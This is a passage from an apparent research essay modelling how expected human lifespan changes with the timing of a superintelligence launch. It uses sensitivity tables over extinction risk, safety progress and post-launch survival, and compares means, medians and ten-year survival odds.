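The table below uses the constant death rate again and varies one input of the main case at a time. The last column gives the change in expected life when the launch moves from four years away to the earlier date. The inputs that change this effect most are listed first.

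| Input | Values tried | Expected life with the earlier launch | Effect of the earlier launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without AI | 10 or 60 | 910 or 1,009 | +157 or −41 |
| Extinction risk of launching today | 10% or 60% | 1,238 or 640 | +53 or −121 |
| Rate of safety progress (λ) | 2% or 50% | 961 or 1,140 | +41 or −79 |
| Pace of safety work | 1x or 3.2x | 999 or 1,085 | −17 or +69 |
| Years left after a successful launch | 60 or 1,400 | 44 or 999 | −3 or −17 |
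| Earlier launch date | 2 years or 1.25 years | 1,007 or 999 | −9 or −17 |

The order depends partly on the ranges, which are a matter of judgement. A narrower range for the starting risk, for example, would move that risk down the list. The order also depends on the question. Life after a successful launch has by far the largest effect on how long people can expect to live, since it moves the total by more than 950 years. It matters far less than a person's own risk of death or the risk of the launch in deciding whether a speedup is good or bad news.

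The speedup has the smallest effect on expected life. If the pace of research doubles every year instead of staying at 2x, the launch is 1.25 years away rather than two, which changes expected life by about eight years. Even if superintelligence arrived today, expected life would be 980 years, only 36 less than with a launch in four years. Measuring the pace of AI research more precisely would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of lifespan in this example.

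Expected life depends much more on the starting risk than on the launch date. With a launch after 1.25 years, each additional percentage point of starting risk lowers expected life by about 12 years, so raising the risk from 30% to 31.4% lowers it as much as the whole change in launch date. News of faster research may also raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk. If it raised the starting risk from 30% to 35%, expected life would fall from 1,016 to 939 years, mostly because of the change in risk rather than the change in date.

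### The spread behind the average

In this example, with the earlier launch, only about 5% of the people alive today live for another 900 to 1,100 years. 3% die before the launch, 26% die in it, and the other 71% live for another 1,400 years on average. The survivors' lifespans vary widely because their risk of death is constant. About one in ten survivors dies within 150 years of the launch, and another one in ten lives for more than 3,200 years after it.

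Most of the average also comes from years more than a century away. In the main case with a launch after four years, people can expect to live for about 71 of the next 100 years, and the other 945 years of their expected life come later. Someone who doubts that anyone can predict death rates centuries ahead has reason to doubt more than nine-tenths of the total.

A forecaster can show the spread by also reporting the median (the time by which half of people have died) and the chance of surviving the next ten years. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* goes further and gives a probability for each way a person's life might end. The table again uses the constant death rate.

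| Case | Mean, 4 years → 1.25 years | Median, 4 years → 1.25 years | Chance of surviving ten years, 4 years → 1.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1,016 → 999 | 520 → 497 | 72.0% → 70.8% |
| λ = 2% | 920 → 961 | 380 → 443 | 65.1% → 68.1% |
| Safety work speeds up fully | 1,016 → 1,085 | 520 → 614 | 72.0% → 76.9% |
| Survivors live 60 more years | 47.2 → 44.0 | 26.1 → 22.5 | 65.4% → 61.6% |
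| 10 years left without AI | 753 → 910 | 100 → 366 | 53.3% → 64.5% |

Whether AI appears to help can depend on whether we use the mean or the median. Without AI, the constant death rate gives a mean of 40 years and a median of 27.7. If survivors live for 60 more years, a launch after four years raises the mean to 47.2 but lowers the median to 26.1. The survivors' longer lives raise the mean, but the deaths at launch bring forward the time by which half of people have died.

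The median can also change abruptly. If the starting risk is 60%, a launch after four years leaves 54% of people alive, and the median is 114 years. A launch after 1.25 years leaves only 46% alive, so the median falls to 1.25 years, the day of the launch. The mean falls by only about 16%, from 761 to 640 years. A forecaster would need to report both figures to show that most people die at the earlier launch and that the survivors gain centuries.

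At US death rates, a 41-year-old has a 97.1% chance of surviving the next decade without AI. In the main case, this falls to 78.8% if the launch comes in four years and to 72.9% if it comes in 1.25 years, even though life expectancy is more than 1,000 years with either launch date.
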